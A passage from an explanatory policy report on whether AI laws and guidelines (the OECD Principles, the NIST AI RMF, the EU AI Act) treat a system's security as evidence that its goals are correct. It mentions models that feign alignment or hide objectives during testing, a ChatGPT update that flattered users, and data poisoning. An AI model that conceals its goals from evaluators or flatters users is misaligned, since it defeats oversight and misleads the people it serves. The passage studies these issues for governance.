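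The categories probably explain more. Franklin's post gives their names and averages but leaves most of the individual risks to an accompanying interactive matrix, so this account of their contents is partly inference. "Security & Conflict" sounds broader than protecting AI systems from attackers, and could include autonomous weapons or AI that helps people attack others. The EU AI Act's average of 0.5 also suggests this, since the Act requires high-risk systems to be cybersecure and would probably score higher if the category covered only that. "Alignment & Control" may also cover more than AI pursuing its own goals. Franklin attributes its high score to tools that drafters and AI companies already have, such as safety evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and disclosure requirements. Monitoring for deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share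 its developers' goals, is among eleven risks with almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments.

The two methods can give conflicting results for the same document, as an invented example shows. Its drafters devote a detailed page to the cybersecurity of AI systems. They also say in passing that people should oversee AI, test it, be able to switch it off and keep it in line with human values, but never describe how an AI system might come to pursue a goal of its own. Suppose that each of Franklin's two categories contains four risks. On security and conflict, the document scores 2 for cybersecurity and 0 for three risks it ignores, such as autonomous weapons, so it averages 0.5. On alignment and control, it scores 1 for each risk, so it averages 1. Under the AGORA rules, the same document covers security well but may not cover AI pursuing its own goals at all, because general calls for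 oversight don't count as addressing that risk.

The two rankings do not contradict each other, because AGORA's federal counts show how many documents mention a topic, while Franklin's averages show how fully a few prominent instruments cover a group of topics. Franklin's scores also depend on one person's judgement, though according to the post, the underlying excerpts and reasoning are public.

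Other classifications would divide the cases differently again. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which maps 70 types of risk onto 18 outside frameworks, has top-level categories for privacy and for security but none named for a system's objectives. Someone using it to classify the April 2025 ChatGPT update would have to choose a heading such as reliability, or autonomy and agency. Security cases would therefore be easy to count, while counting cases of wrong goals would require collecting them from several categories.

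### Earlier reviews of ethics guidelines

Before laws were numerous enough to count, researchers counted ethics guidelines, and their categories often put security and safety together.

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. "Non-maleficence", the duty to do no harm, appeared in 60. This category included the terms safety, security, harm and prevention, so a guideline requiring protection against hackers and one requiring that AI not harm its users would both count towards the 60. It also included "integrity", meaning a person's bodily or mental integrity, a third meaning beside the two in NIST's glossary. The category closest to a system's purpose was probably beneficence, or doing good,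 which appeared in 41 documents. Jobin and colleagues remarked that guidelines often mention promoting good but rarely define it.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in about 80% of them. One row of the comparison combined safety with cybersecurity. Another combined human oversight, control and auditing, so a guideline could be marked in that row for requiring either an audit trail or that a person be able to overrule the machine. Hagendorff argued that the most common requirements were those that lend themselves to technical solutions. Franklin gave a similar explanation for the pattern six years later.

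*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 sets of principles and found a combined "safety and security" theme in 81% of them. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, with auditing requirements counted under accountability. The paper defines safety as a system working properly and avoiding unintended harm, and security as resisting outside threats, but the 81% figure combines the two. Safety in this sense covers both reliable operation and the choice of a good objective.

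They found "promotion of human values" in 69% of the 36 documents, or 25, and safety and security in 29. At least half of the documents must therefore contain both themes, since $25 + 29 - 36 = 18$. Many sets of principles, then, mention both integrity and something about purpose, whereas most federal documents that mention security don't mention AI pursuing its own goals. This is surely in part because a set of principles is meant to list everything its authors care about, while a bill usually has a single purpose.

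The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023), covered 200 documents. The most common principle, found in 82.5% of them, combined transparency, explainability and auditability. The next, found in 78%, combined reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, so it doesn't separate signing a model file from choosing the right target for the model. Another principle, "human-centeredness/alignment", covered documents that call for AI to follow human values. But Corrêa and colleagues noted that drafters often use it as a catch-all for whatever people value, including privacy. This category can therefore include integrity measures, even though a reader might take it as evidence of attention to goals.

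Ready Research's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, a draft from the MIT project's work on mitigation measures, still merges these topics. Its category "Technical & Security Controls" lists security, safety and alignment with human values among its aims. This grouping is convenient for an engineer looking up what to install, and the taxonomy does not claim that security produces alignment. However, the category total doesn't show how many measures concern each aim.

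### Counting claims instead of mentions

The reviews described here all count mentions or grade coverage, so none of them measures how often drafters treat an intact system as proof of a correct goal, as the complaint alleges. For example, two laws could both warn that a model may come to pursue objectives nobody chose. One might require developers only to encrypt the weights and keep logs, while the other also requires tests of what the model does when its instructions conflict with its users' interests. The two laws would score the same on a count of mentions, because both mention security and goals, but the complaint would apply only to the first.

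The study closest in design is *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). For each of 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, Seth and Sankarapu ask whether the evidence it accepts could support the claims it requires. For instance, testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective by observing its behaviour, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

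Seth and Sankarapu compare the model access that each instrument's evidence depends on with the access independent evaluators can usually get. Of the seven cases they discuss most closely, they judge that special access arrangements could close the gap in five but could not currently do so for California's SB-53. Singapore's testing framework does best because outsiders can already check some of its claims.

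However, they studied behavioural testing and did not set out to code whether an instrument accepts a signed model file as proof of a good goal. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Both also work for a company, Lexsi Labs, and part of their coding rests on a judgement about what access evaluators should have. Their unit of analysis, a claim paired with the evidence for it, is also the one needed for the complaint about integrity.

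To settle the matter, a study would need to find every passage where a document names the risk of a wrong goal or asserts that a system is safe, trustworthy or aligned. For each passage, coders would record what evidence the drafters require and whether it concerns the state of the system, the choice of its goal, or both. They would then give the document one of the five labels, or mark it as too vague to label. They would also have to search documents that never mention goal risks, because the AGORA categories could miss an unsupported claim there that secure means aligned.

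Two people should code each passage without seeing the other's answers, and a simple percentage of agreement would flatter them. Suppose each marks 20 of 400 passages as equating integrity with alignment, and they agree on only 8 of those. They still agree on 376 passages out of 400, or 94%, because most passages are obviously not examples. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

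$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37.$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so at 0.37 the researchers would need to sharpen their definitions before coding anything else. A language model could then do most of the reading, once it had matched the human coders on a test set with plenty of true examples, for which six documents would be too few.

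Researchers would need to sample laws, technical standards, official guidance, company policies and statements of principle separately, because the difference between the federal documents and the sets of principles suggests that drafters of different types of document behave differently. To estimate a share of around 10% to within three percentage points, they would need about 385 documents of each type. Few types include that many, so the researchers could read every document of most types.

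The coders would also have to choose the denominator in advance. If 12 of the 38 federal documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals addressed that risk with integrity measures alone, they would make up 32% of that group but under 2% of all 684 documents. The 32% figure would be the fairer test of the complaint, because a drafter who never mentions goals has not offered anything as proof that a system's goals are correct. Before counting any of the 12, the coders would need to follow cross-references, because a law that requires only encryption and logs may leave the testing of goals to a separate standard.

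## The OECD AI Principles and the NIST risk framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of principles drawn from them the next month. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Later drafters borrow from both texts. The OECD lists secure operation and beneficial purposes side by side without relating them. NIST tells organisations to gather separate evidence on security, validity and fairness, but lets each organisation set the objectives against which it judges its own system.

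### The five OECD principles

The principles form the first part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD revised in November 2023 and May 2024. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to implement it. The table summarises the current wording.

| Principle | What the OECD asks for |
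|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth, sustainability and well-being | Aim for outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Respect these values throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Disclose what the system can and cannot do, and let people whom an output harms challenge it |
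| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Make sure the system works appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions |
| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for the system's proper functioning and for the other principles, keep traceable records, and manage risks |

The OECD AI Principles include integrity measures in several places, with privacy in the second principle, security in the fourth and traceable records in the fifth. The first two principles are the closest to goal correctness.

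The fourth principle could also apply to a system's goals, depending on how one reads it. Systems must "function appropriately" and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks, but the OECD does not define "appropriately". The engineers of the invented hospital booking system, which aims for the shortest average wait, could argue that it functions appropriately whenever it lowers the average. A seriously ill patient at the back of the queue would disagree, and the wording allows either view.

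The OECD's definition of an AI system is more precise about objectives. Since the 2023 revision, it has covered systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective could be an unwritten one, such as the preference for frequent callers that the booking system learned from old records. The OECD therefore recognises that a system's objective may differ from anything its designers stated, but none of its five principles calls for designers to check whether it does.

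### What the 2024 revision added

The fourth principle originally relied heavily on records. The OECD's explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, describes traceability and risk management as two ways to keep systems robust, safe and secure. In 2024 the OECD moved both to the accountability principle, which it considered the most appropriate place for them. This is a modest improvement for anyone worried about integrity being treated as a substitute for good goals, because under accountability the records support answers about all five principles, including the one on well-being.

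The OECD then added a clause to the fourth principle calling for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The clause also applies to an intact system doing what its owner approved, because it does not require an intruder or a malfunction. OpenAI took this kind of action in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model flatter users.

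However, someone has to recognise the behaviour as undesired before they can use the mechanism. Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could already depart from the algorithm's scores, but they corrected little of the bias. The OECD doesn't specify who decides whether behaviour is undesired, or what they should compare it with.

Another new clause calls for mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity", which here concerns misinformation and disinformation, not tampering with a system. The word "integrity" appears nowhere else in the five principles, so a researcher searching for it would find this clause and miss the security requirement.

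### Whether the OECD asks for evidence about objectives

None of the OECD principles requires evidence that a system's objective is right. The first describes good outcomes but does not require anyone to show that a system produces them. The third lets people challenge an output, which helps only those who know they have lost something. Patients the high-risk care algorithm passed over would probably never have heard of the programme.

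Of the OECD's recommendations, risk management comes closest to addressing whether a system's goal is correct. The OECD calls for it at each phase of a system's life, including planning and design, and lists harmful bias and threats to human rights among the risks. A careful team could use it to ask whether medical spending is a fair stand-in for medical need, but a team that listed only the usual security and privacy risks could still plausibly say it had followed the principle.

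The OECD Principles belong under *lists together* rather than *substitutes*, because the OECD calls the five principles "complementary" and wants readers to consider them "as a whole". A supplier therefore can't satisfy the security principle and ignore the rest. But the OECD never explains how evidence for one principle bears on another, or what evidence would be needed to support a claim about beneficial outcomes. Test procedures would fit poorly in a few pages meant for dozens of governments, and the OECD has instructed its digital policy committee to write practical guidance. Still, the short text is the part that other drafters copy most easily.

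### One heading in the UAE's guidelines

The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022) repeats the OECD's phrase about stewardship "in pursuit of beneficial outcomes for people and the planet", although the United Arab Emirates is not an OECD member. The guidelines set out eight non-binding principles for systems that make or inform significant decisions. The fifth is titled "Robust, Safe and Secure AI".

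The OECD had already grouped "robust, safe and secure" together, and the UAE's document puts much more under that heading. Systems should resist data poisoning (the corruption of training data) and model leakage. They should have a fallback plan, give reproducible results, and let designated people reverse their decisions. The heading also covers an international arms race in autonomous weapons and a requirement that systems inform significant decisions impartially. A company that reports compliance with it could therefore mean almost anything from encryption to fairness. A system with a bad goal can easily give reproducible results. For example, an algorithm that predicts medical costs can give the same patient the same misleading score every time.

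One line under the heading does concern goals. The UAE text calls for continued monitoring of whether a system "meets goals, purposes and intended application", which checks the system against goals somebody has already chosen.

The guidelines' definition of bias has a similar limit. They ask developers to avoid "non-operational bias", which is bias that either is not a design feature or is not important to the system's stated purpose. If the stated purpose of the hospital's system is the shortest average wait, favouring quick cases is both a design feature and important to that purpose. It therefore falls outside the definition, even though the sickest patients are worse off. The guideline most likely to protect them is a different one, which asks developers to consider whether people in the same circumstances receive equal treatment. It may not help either, because patients with complicated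 cases are not in the same circumstances as patients with simple ones.

Other parts of the guidelines call for better evidence. Organisations should document what their "fairness objective stands for" and why they considered it the most suitable. Under the sixth principle, on human values, they could identify the norms of the community that a system will serve. The guidelines then call for the result to be "evaluated specifically against the norms that the community expects". This requires evidence about the goal itself, which no security test would provide.

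The guidelines as a whole therefore get the label *separates*, although the fifth heading alone only lists things together. The label describes what evidence the guidelines call for, and much of their wording is soft, such as "could" and "should consider". A community's norms can also be unjust, so a system could conform to them and still have a bad goal. Still, a coder who read only the eight headings would have missed the most useful passages.

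### The characteristics of trustworthy AI in the NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* is much longer and more practical than the OECD Principles. It is a voluntary framework for organisations that design, build, buy or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems and gives each its own line in the part on measurement. The examples in the table apply these characteristics to the invented booking system.

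| Characteristic | What the hospital could check |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Whether the system meets the requirements for booking appointments, and keeps doing so |
| Safe | Whether a ranking error could endanger a patient, and what happens when the system fails |
| Secure and resilient | Whether outsiders can alter the model, and how quickly the service recovers from an attack |
| Accountable and transparent | Whether staff know who is responsible, and patients can learn how the system is used |
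| Explainable and interpretable | Whether a doctor can understand why one patient ranks above another |
| Privacy-enhanced | Whether referral letters stay confidential |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Whether some groups of patients wait longer than others with equal need |

NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. Its stated reason is that systems that are inaccurate, unreliable or unable to cope with new data and settings create and increase risks. NIST seems to think the other characteristics are worth little in a system that can't do its job. For example, if a model ranked patients at random, strong encryption would protect their letters, but the bookings would still be useless.

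NIST treats validity as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy AI system. It describes "accurate but opaque" systems as undesirable, along with systems that are secure, private and transparent but inaccurate.

### Why validity depends on the requirements

NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". The framework's definition of reliability also refers to performing "as required". Both definitions depend on the written requirements, so a system that meets a mistaken requirement can still count as valid and reliable.

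Whether the real hospital algorithm counts as valid depends on that wording. It is valid if the requirement is to predict medical spending, but not if it is to find the patients with the most complex health needs. A good validator would have used the second requirement, which was the product's stated purpose, but accuracy tests tend to compare predictions with the training target.

A simple inequality shows why better accuracy does not repair a wrong requirement. Let $d(A,B)$ be the average number of places by which two rankings of the same patients differ. Then

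$$d(\text{model}, \text{need}) \ge d(\text{cost}, \text{need}) - d(\text{model}, \text{cost}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranking of patients by cost differs from a ranking by need by 20 places on average, and that the model reproduces the cost ranking to within 3 places. The model's ranking must then differ from the need ranking by at least 17 places on average. If engineers improve the model until it predicts cost perfectly, that difference becomes exactly 20. Their test would show no error because it measures only how well the model predicts cost, but the error that harms patients would remain.

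NIST's guidance on operating a system repeatedly uses words such as "intended". NIST says organisations should validate that a system performs "consistently as intended", determine before proceeding whether it achieves its "intended purposes and stated objectives", and be able to deactivate systems whose results are "inconsistent with intended use". The OECD's clause on overriding systems is broader, since it covers undue harm whether or not anyone intended the use. NIST partly covers such harm elsewhere by advising organisations to stop development and deployment when a system's risks are unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring.

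### What NIST asks before a system is built

The best defence of the NIST framework is that it does not treat requirements as given. The framework divides risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and covers a system's purpose mainly under Map. After completing Map, an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or use the system at all.

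Under Map, the organisation records the system's intended purposes and its own assumptions about them, along with the system's expected users and possible effects on individuals, communities and society. It should gather requirements from the relevant people, who by NIST's definitions can include members of affected communities, and estimate the likelihood and size of each effect using public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. NIST's example of a requirement, that a system respect its users' privacy, is an integrity measure, but the instruction also applies to a requirement about who should get care first.

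Two less prominent items in the NIST framework would have been especially useful for the hospital algorithm and ChatGPT. Map includes "construct validation", checking that a measure captures the idea it stands for. Serious construct validation of the hospital algorithm would have led someone to ask whether spending measures illness. Under Measure, organisations should regularly review the "appropriateness of AI metrics". Such a review at OpenAI could have examined whether a thumbs-up shows that an answer was good for the user or only that the user enjoyed it.

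NIST also warns against relying on a single characteristic. It lists "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable and writes that addressing the characteristics individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness". In the same chapter, also published online as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST adds that a transparent system is "not necessarily" accurate, secure or fair, though it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is. Records and disclosure can therefore help people find a bad goal, but they don't show that a system's goal is good.

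The framework's label is *separates*. NIST lists validity, fairness and effects on people as separate results to demonstrate or evaluate, so a supplier with flawless security documentation would still need to provide evidence of each. Few general documents make this separation so explicit.

Even so, an organisation can follow the framework and keep a poor objective, such as a hospital's "shortest average wait", because the Map function only requires purposes to be "understood and documented". NIST does not set how much risk an organisation should accept, and it recommends consulting affected communities only as far as the organisation's own risk tolerance makes necessary. Users may also choose which categories to apply, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that it uses the framework after working through little more than the security and privacy items. A buyer can check this by asking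 for the list of characteristics the supplier did not measure, which NIST tells organisations to document.

### NIST's later work on security, agents and testing

The framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Removing them could affect how organisations examine their goals, because NIST recommends diverse teams in the 2023 text partly for being more open about their assumptions about a system's purpose. The items on affected communities and construct validation do not depend on that wording, so they could remain.

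Much of NIST's new work since then concerns security. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile*, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The National Law Review describes the profile's subject as the "new cybersecurity risks and opportunities that AI introduces". NIST is also preparing AI versions of its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. These build on existing controls, as NIST researcher Martin Stanley explained in GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*. Judging by these descriptions, neither project addresses goals, which is reasonable for security guidance.

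Silence about goal correctness is harder to defend for AI agents, because they act on their objectives with little supervision. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) summarises the initiative's concerns as "interoperability, identity and security". ExecutiveGov lists its three priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. These would help the hospital confirm that a booking agent is the one it authorised and has access only to the appointment calendar, but an agent that met both conditions could still keep booking the quick cases first.

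The law firm Pillsbury expects the initiative to also cover testing, including "agent performance, resilience, security posture and compliance". Performance tests could reveal a bad objective if their designers looked at the effects on people. The announced priorities don't commit them to doing this, so for now the initiative also counts as *silent*.

Agents also appear in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note for planned guidance on critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The note gives the example of agents that respond to cyberattacks within "tested, evaluated, validated, and verified guardrails". Guardrails limit what an agent may do while pursuing its goal. An agent whose goal was to minimise the number of open incidents could stay within every limit and still close incidents without fixing them. The note also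 promises help with "requirements analysis", which might catch such a badly chosen goal, but it ties the analysis to operators' "performance and reliability expectations". It lists hardening systems and setting requirements together, and leaves the relation between them to the later guidance.

NIST's work on testing comes closest to addressing goals. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, offers a four-stage method for building a custom assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation starts from its own testing objectives, then runs the system through "events" that produce data on whatever it wants to measure. The aim is to produce evidence that a system can meet "individual or organizational goals while minimizing negative impacts".

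This draft *separates* system integrity from goal correctness, because a supplier with a flawless security file would still have to show how the system performs. But the organisation supplies the goals, as it does in a planned testing standard that NIST is drafting for standards bodies to take up, which rests on "organization-defined requirements and objectives". An insurer that wanted to predict spending could therefore run an excellent assessment of the hospital algorithm and pass it. Because the draft also addresses negative impacts, testers have a reason to look further, if they think to compare the algorithm's scores with patients' health.

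The AI Action Plan names NIST directly in more than 25 of its actions, according to NIST (2026). One task in the plan is to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, which tests what a model favours regardless of what its developer intended. A model could pass every integrity check and still fail this evaluation, since its developer may have approved answers that match those talking points. The evaluation covers only one fault, which the White House chose in advance, and only models from one country. Testers could use the same approach to check whether a chatbot flatters its users or a hospital's software neglects its sickest patients, but someone would first have to decide that those faults were worth looking for.

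## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) turns into law much of what the OECD and NIST only recommend. Its main duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, and the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In both cases, security is only one of several duties. But providers mostly decide what a system is for and how much risk is acceptable. The high-risk duties also do not start until December 2027.

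### A recruitment tool that copies past decisions

Suppose a software company sells a chain of shops a tool that ranks job applicants. The company trained it on eight years of the chain's records to predict which applicants the managers would have invited to interview. In those years the managers turned away most people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers returning to work, although these applicants would have done the job just as well. The tool now ranks such applicants low. Its target is wrong because the managers' past choices are a poor measure of who would do the job well, even though nobody has tampered with the tool and it predicts those choices accurately.

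The Act classes tools that filter or rank job applicants as high-risk. The table summarises five of the duties that follow.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data | Manage the training and test data, including assumptions about what they measure |
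| 12 | Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 14 | Human oversight | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it |

### The provider's own statement of purpose

Several of these duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Article 3 also defines a system's *performance* as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law, and the CEE Legal Matters article *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* suggests that it may largely decide which companies bear the Act's regulatory burden.

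The provider therefore writes the standard its own product must meet. The recruitment company's tool performs very well if the company's brochure promises to "predict which applicants your managers would interview", but badly if it promises to "find the best applicants". Including sales material in the definition is a useful safeguard because the first promise would be hard to sell, though a cautious lawyer could still choose that narrower wording.

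Lawmakers relied on the provider's statement again in July 2026, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. Under one of its recitals (the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law), an AI component performs a safety function in a product if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

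The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is external and can differ from them. Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a cost function. Implicit objectives are goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour, and they may arise from the training data. For example, a recruitment tool could have the explicit objective of matching past hiring decisions, the implicit objective of avoiding people with career gaps, and the intended purpose of finding good applicants.

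The Commission's guidelines explain how goals go wrong more clearly than the OECD does. But the Commission wrote them to help companies work out whether their product counts as AI. The guidelines are not binding, and they contain no instruction for providers to check that a system's objectives match its purpose.

### Poisoned data and honest records

Article 15 contains the main security rules for high-risk systems. These systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI. These include data poisoning, as well as *model poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts a ready-made component that the developer builds on. They also include attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make a model err, such as a CV with hidden text that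 raises its score.

The rules on data poisoning apply only when a third party has altered the data. Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants have career gaps and 1,000 do not. Managers invited 500 from each group to interview, but an intruder then changed 300 of the first group's invitations to rejections, so the training file shows 200 invitations for applicants with gaps and 500 for those without. A provider with no defence against this poisoning could be in breach of Article 15. If the managers had invited 200 and 500 themselves, the file and the tool trained on it could be identical, and the same people would lose their interviews, but the poisoning rules would not apply.

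Article 15 also covers accuracy, and the provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. The recruitment company could truthfully declare 95% agreement with the managers' decisions. This figure might reassure a careless buyer, but anyone who read the metric carefully would learn that the system's target had been to match those decisions.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) interprets the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. On this reading, both properties protect whatever purpose the provider has chosen, because of how Article 3 defines performance. An attack that stops the recruitment tool from copying the managers would be a disruption, even if the applicants gained from it.

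One rule in Article 15 does limit what a system learns. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Suppose the recruitment tool retrains each year on the interviews it has arranged, and each round cuts the invitation rate for people with career gaps by a quarter. After three rounds, the rate has fallen from 20% to about 8%. The rule would require the provider to address that decline, but not to correct the original difference between 20% and 50%.

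*For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a corporate lawyer who comments on EU AI rules, makes a similar division. It treats Article 15 as the core of the Act's security obligations and argues that secure systems can still do harm if they are not aligned. In the comments, the lawyer adds that the vast majority of policymakers they have talked to think alignment is "some sort of security ideal". That is one person's impression, but it is direct testimony that people who work on AI policy confuse security with alignment.

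The wording of the AI Act does not contain the same confusion. For example, a high-risk system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Omnibus makes this rule more visible but does not extend it, so the provider must still meet the AI Act's requirements on data and risk management separately.

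### Logs and overseers

The logs required by Article 12 have three uses, according to the text reproduced in *Article 12 Record-Keeping* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a "substantial modification", they support monitoring after sale, and they let deployers monitor the system in operation. A substantial modification is an unplanned change after release that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose, so looking for one is close to an integrity check. The recruitment tool would pass because it has not changed. If its logs include scores, someone could use them to compare applicants with and without career gaps, but Article 12 does not require that comparison.

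Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider has to help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These powers would be more useful with an erratic tool than with the chain's hiring tool. The overseers at the chain are probably the managers whose decisions trained it, and its shortlists will look right to them because they would have picked the same people. They will also never interview the good applicants it ranks last. Someone from outside the chain might do better, though the doctors who used the hospital algorithm had no part in building it and still corrected little of its bias.

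### The assumptions behind the data

Article 10 contains the rule that best fits the recruitment tool's fault. A provider's data practices must cover its assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The company used past invitations to measure suitability, so it would have to state that assumption. It must also examine its data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty applies equally to the poisoned file and the honest one. It resembles the construct validation that NIST recommends, but it is legally binding.

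However, a provider could formulate an assumption, such as "past invitations reflect suitability", without testing it. The bias examination would then have to reveal the fault, and it might not if the records contain no information on sex or parenthood.

An inspector can also use the technical documentation to examine a system's objective. Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to state the system's intended purpose and, in the design specifications, to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", according to the copy published by Mishcon de Reya. By comparing the two entries, an inspector could see, for example, that a tool sold for finding the best applicants optimises for agreement with past managers. This requirement is the closest the high-risk rules come to requiring evidence about an objective.

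Few outsiders will read the file before the tool goes on sale. The company assesses its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only sensitive use listed in the Act that currently involves an independent assessment body. An authority can demand the documentation later, but it would need a reason to pick this tool.

### Harm to people under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the system can pose even when people use it for its stated purpose. If the company honestly promises in its brochure only to predict managers' choices, it must still consider how those predictions affect applicants, who have a right not to suffer discrimination. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as the chain using the scores to choose staff for redundancy, and any risks found through monitoring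 after sale. Khlaaf argues that safety analysis must cover harm arising from the intent itself, and EU law requires this for these risks.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit would not excuse the recruitment company, because the training target is a design choice. The company could, for instance, train the tool on scores from a practical work test. Performance reviews would be a worse replacement, since they exist only for people the managers hired.

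Article 9 still covers less than goal correctness. Suppose the tool had learned to prefer long cover letters instead. The chain would hire worse staff and good applicants would miss out, but if long letters were equally common in every group, it would be hard to find a risk to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament and Council list the risks that the high-risk requirements address as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency. Rejecting mothers falls under bias, but a preference for long letters has no obvious place on the list because a badly chosen objective is not listed as a separate risk.

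Two other parts of Article 9 leave the decision to the provider. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and for a recruitment tool the provider makes that judgement first. Tests must use metrics the provider has set in advance to show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. With the narrow brochure, agreement with past managers would be a suitable metric.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what harm those people could suffer and what they will do if it occurs. This means an organisation other than the company that built the system examines its effects on people. A city council that bought the recruitment tool would, if it did the assessment properly, consider the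 effects on people with career gaps. But the duty falls mainly on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with certain lenders and insurers, so a private chain of shops would not have to carry out the assessment.

The high-risk rules as a whole get the label *separates* because a provider with flawless security must still analyse harm to people, state its data assumptions and record what the system optimises for. Taken alone, the logging rule and the security rules in Article 15 are *silent* on goals, but this is not a flaw, since other articles cover harm. Franklin's scores rated the Act higher on alignment and control than on security and conflict, which is consistent with this reading.

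### Duties in force in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from the Omnibus and from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| General provisions and the first banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
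| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Most other rules, including transparency towards users | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

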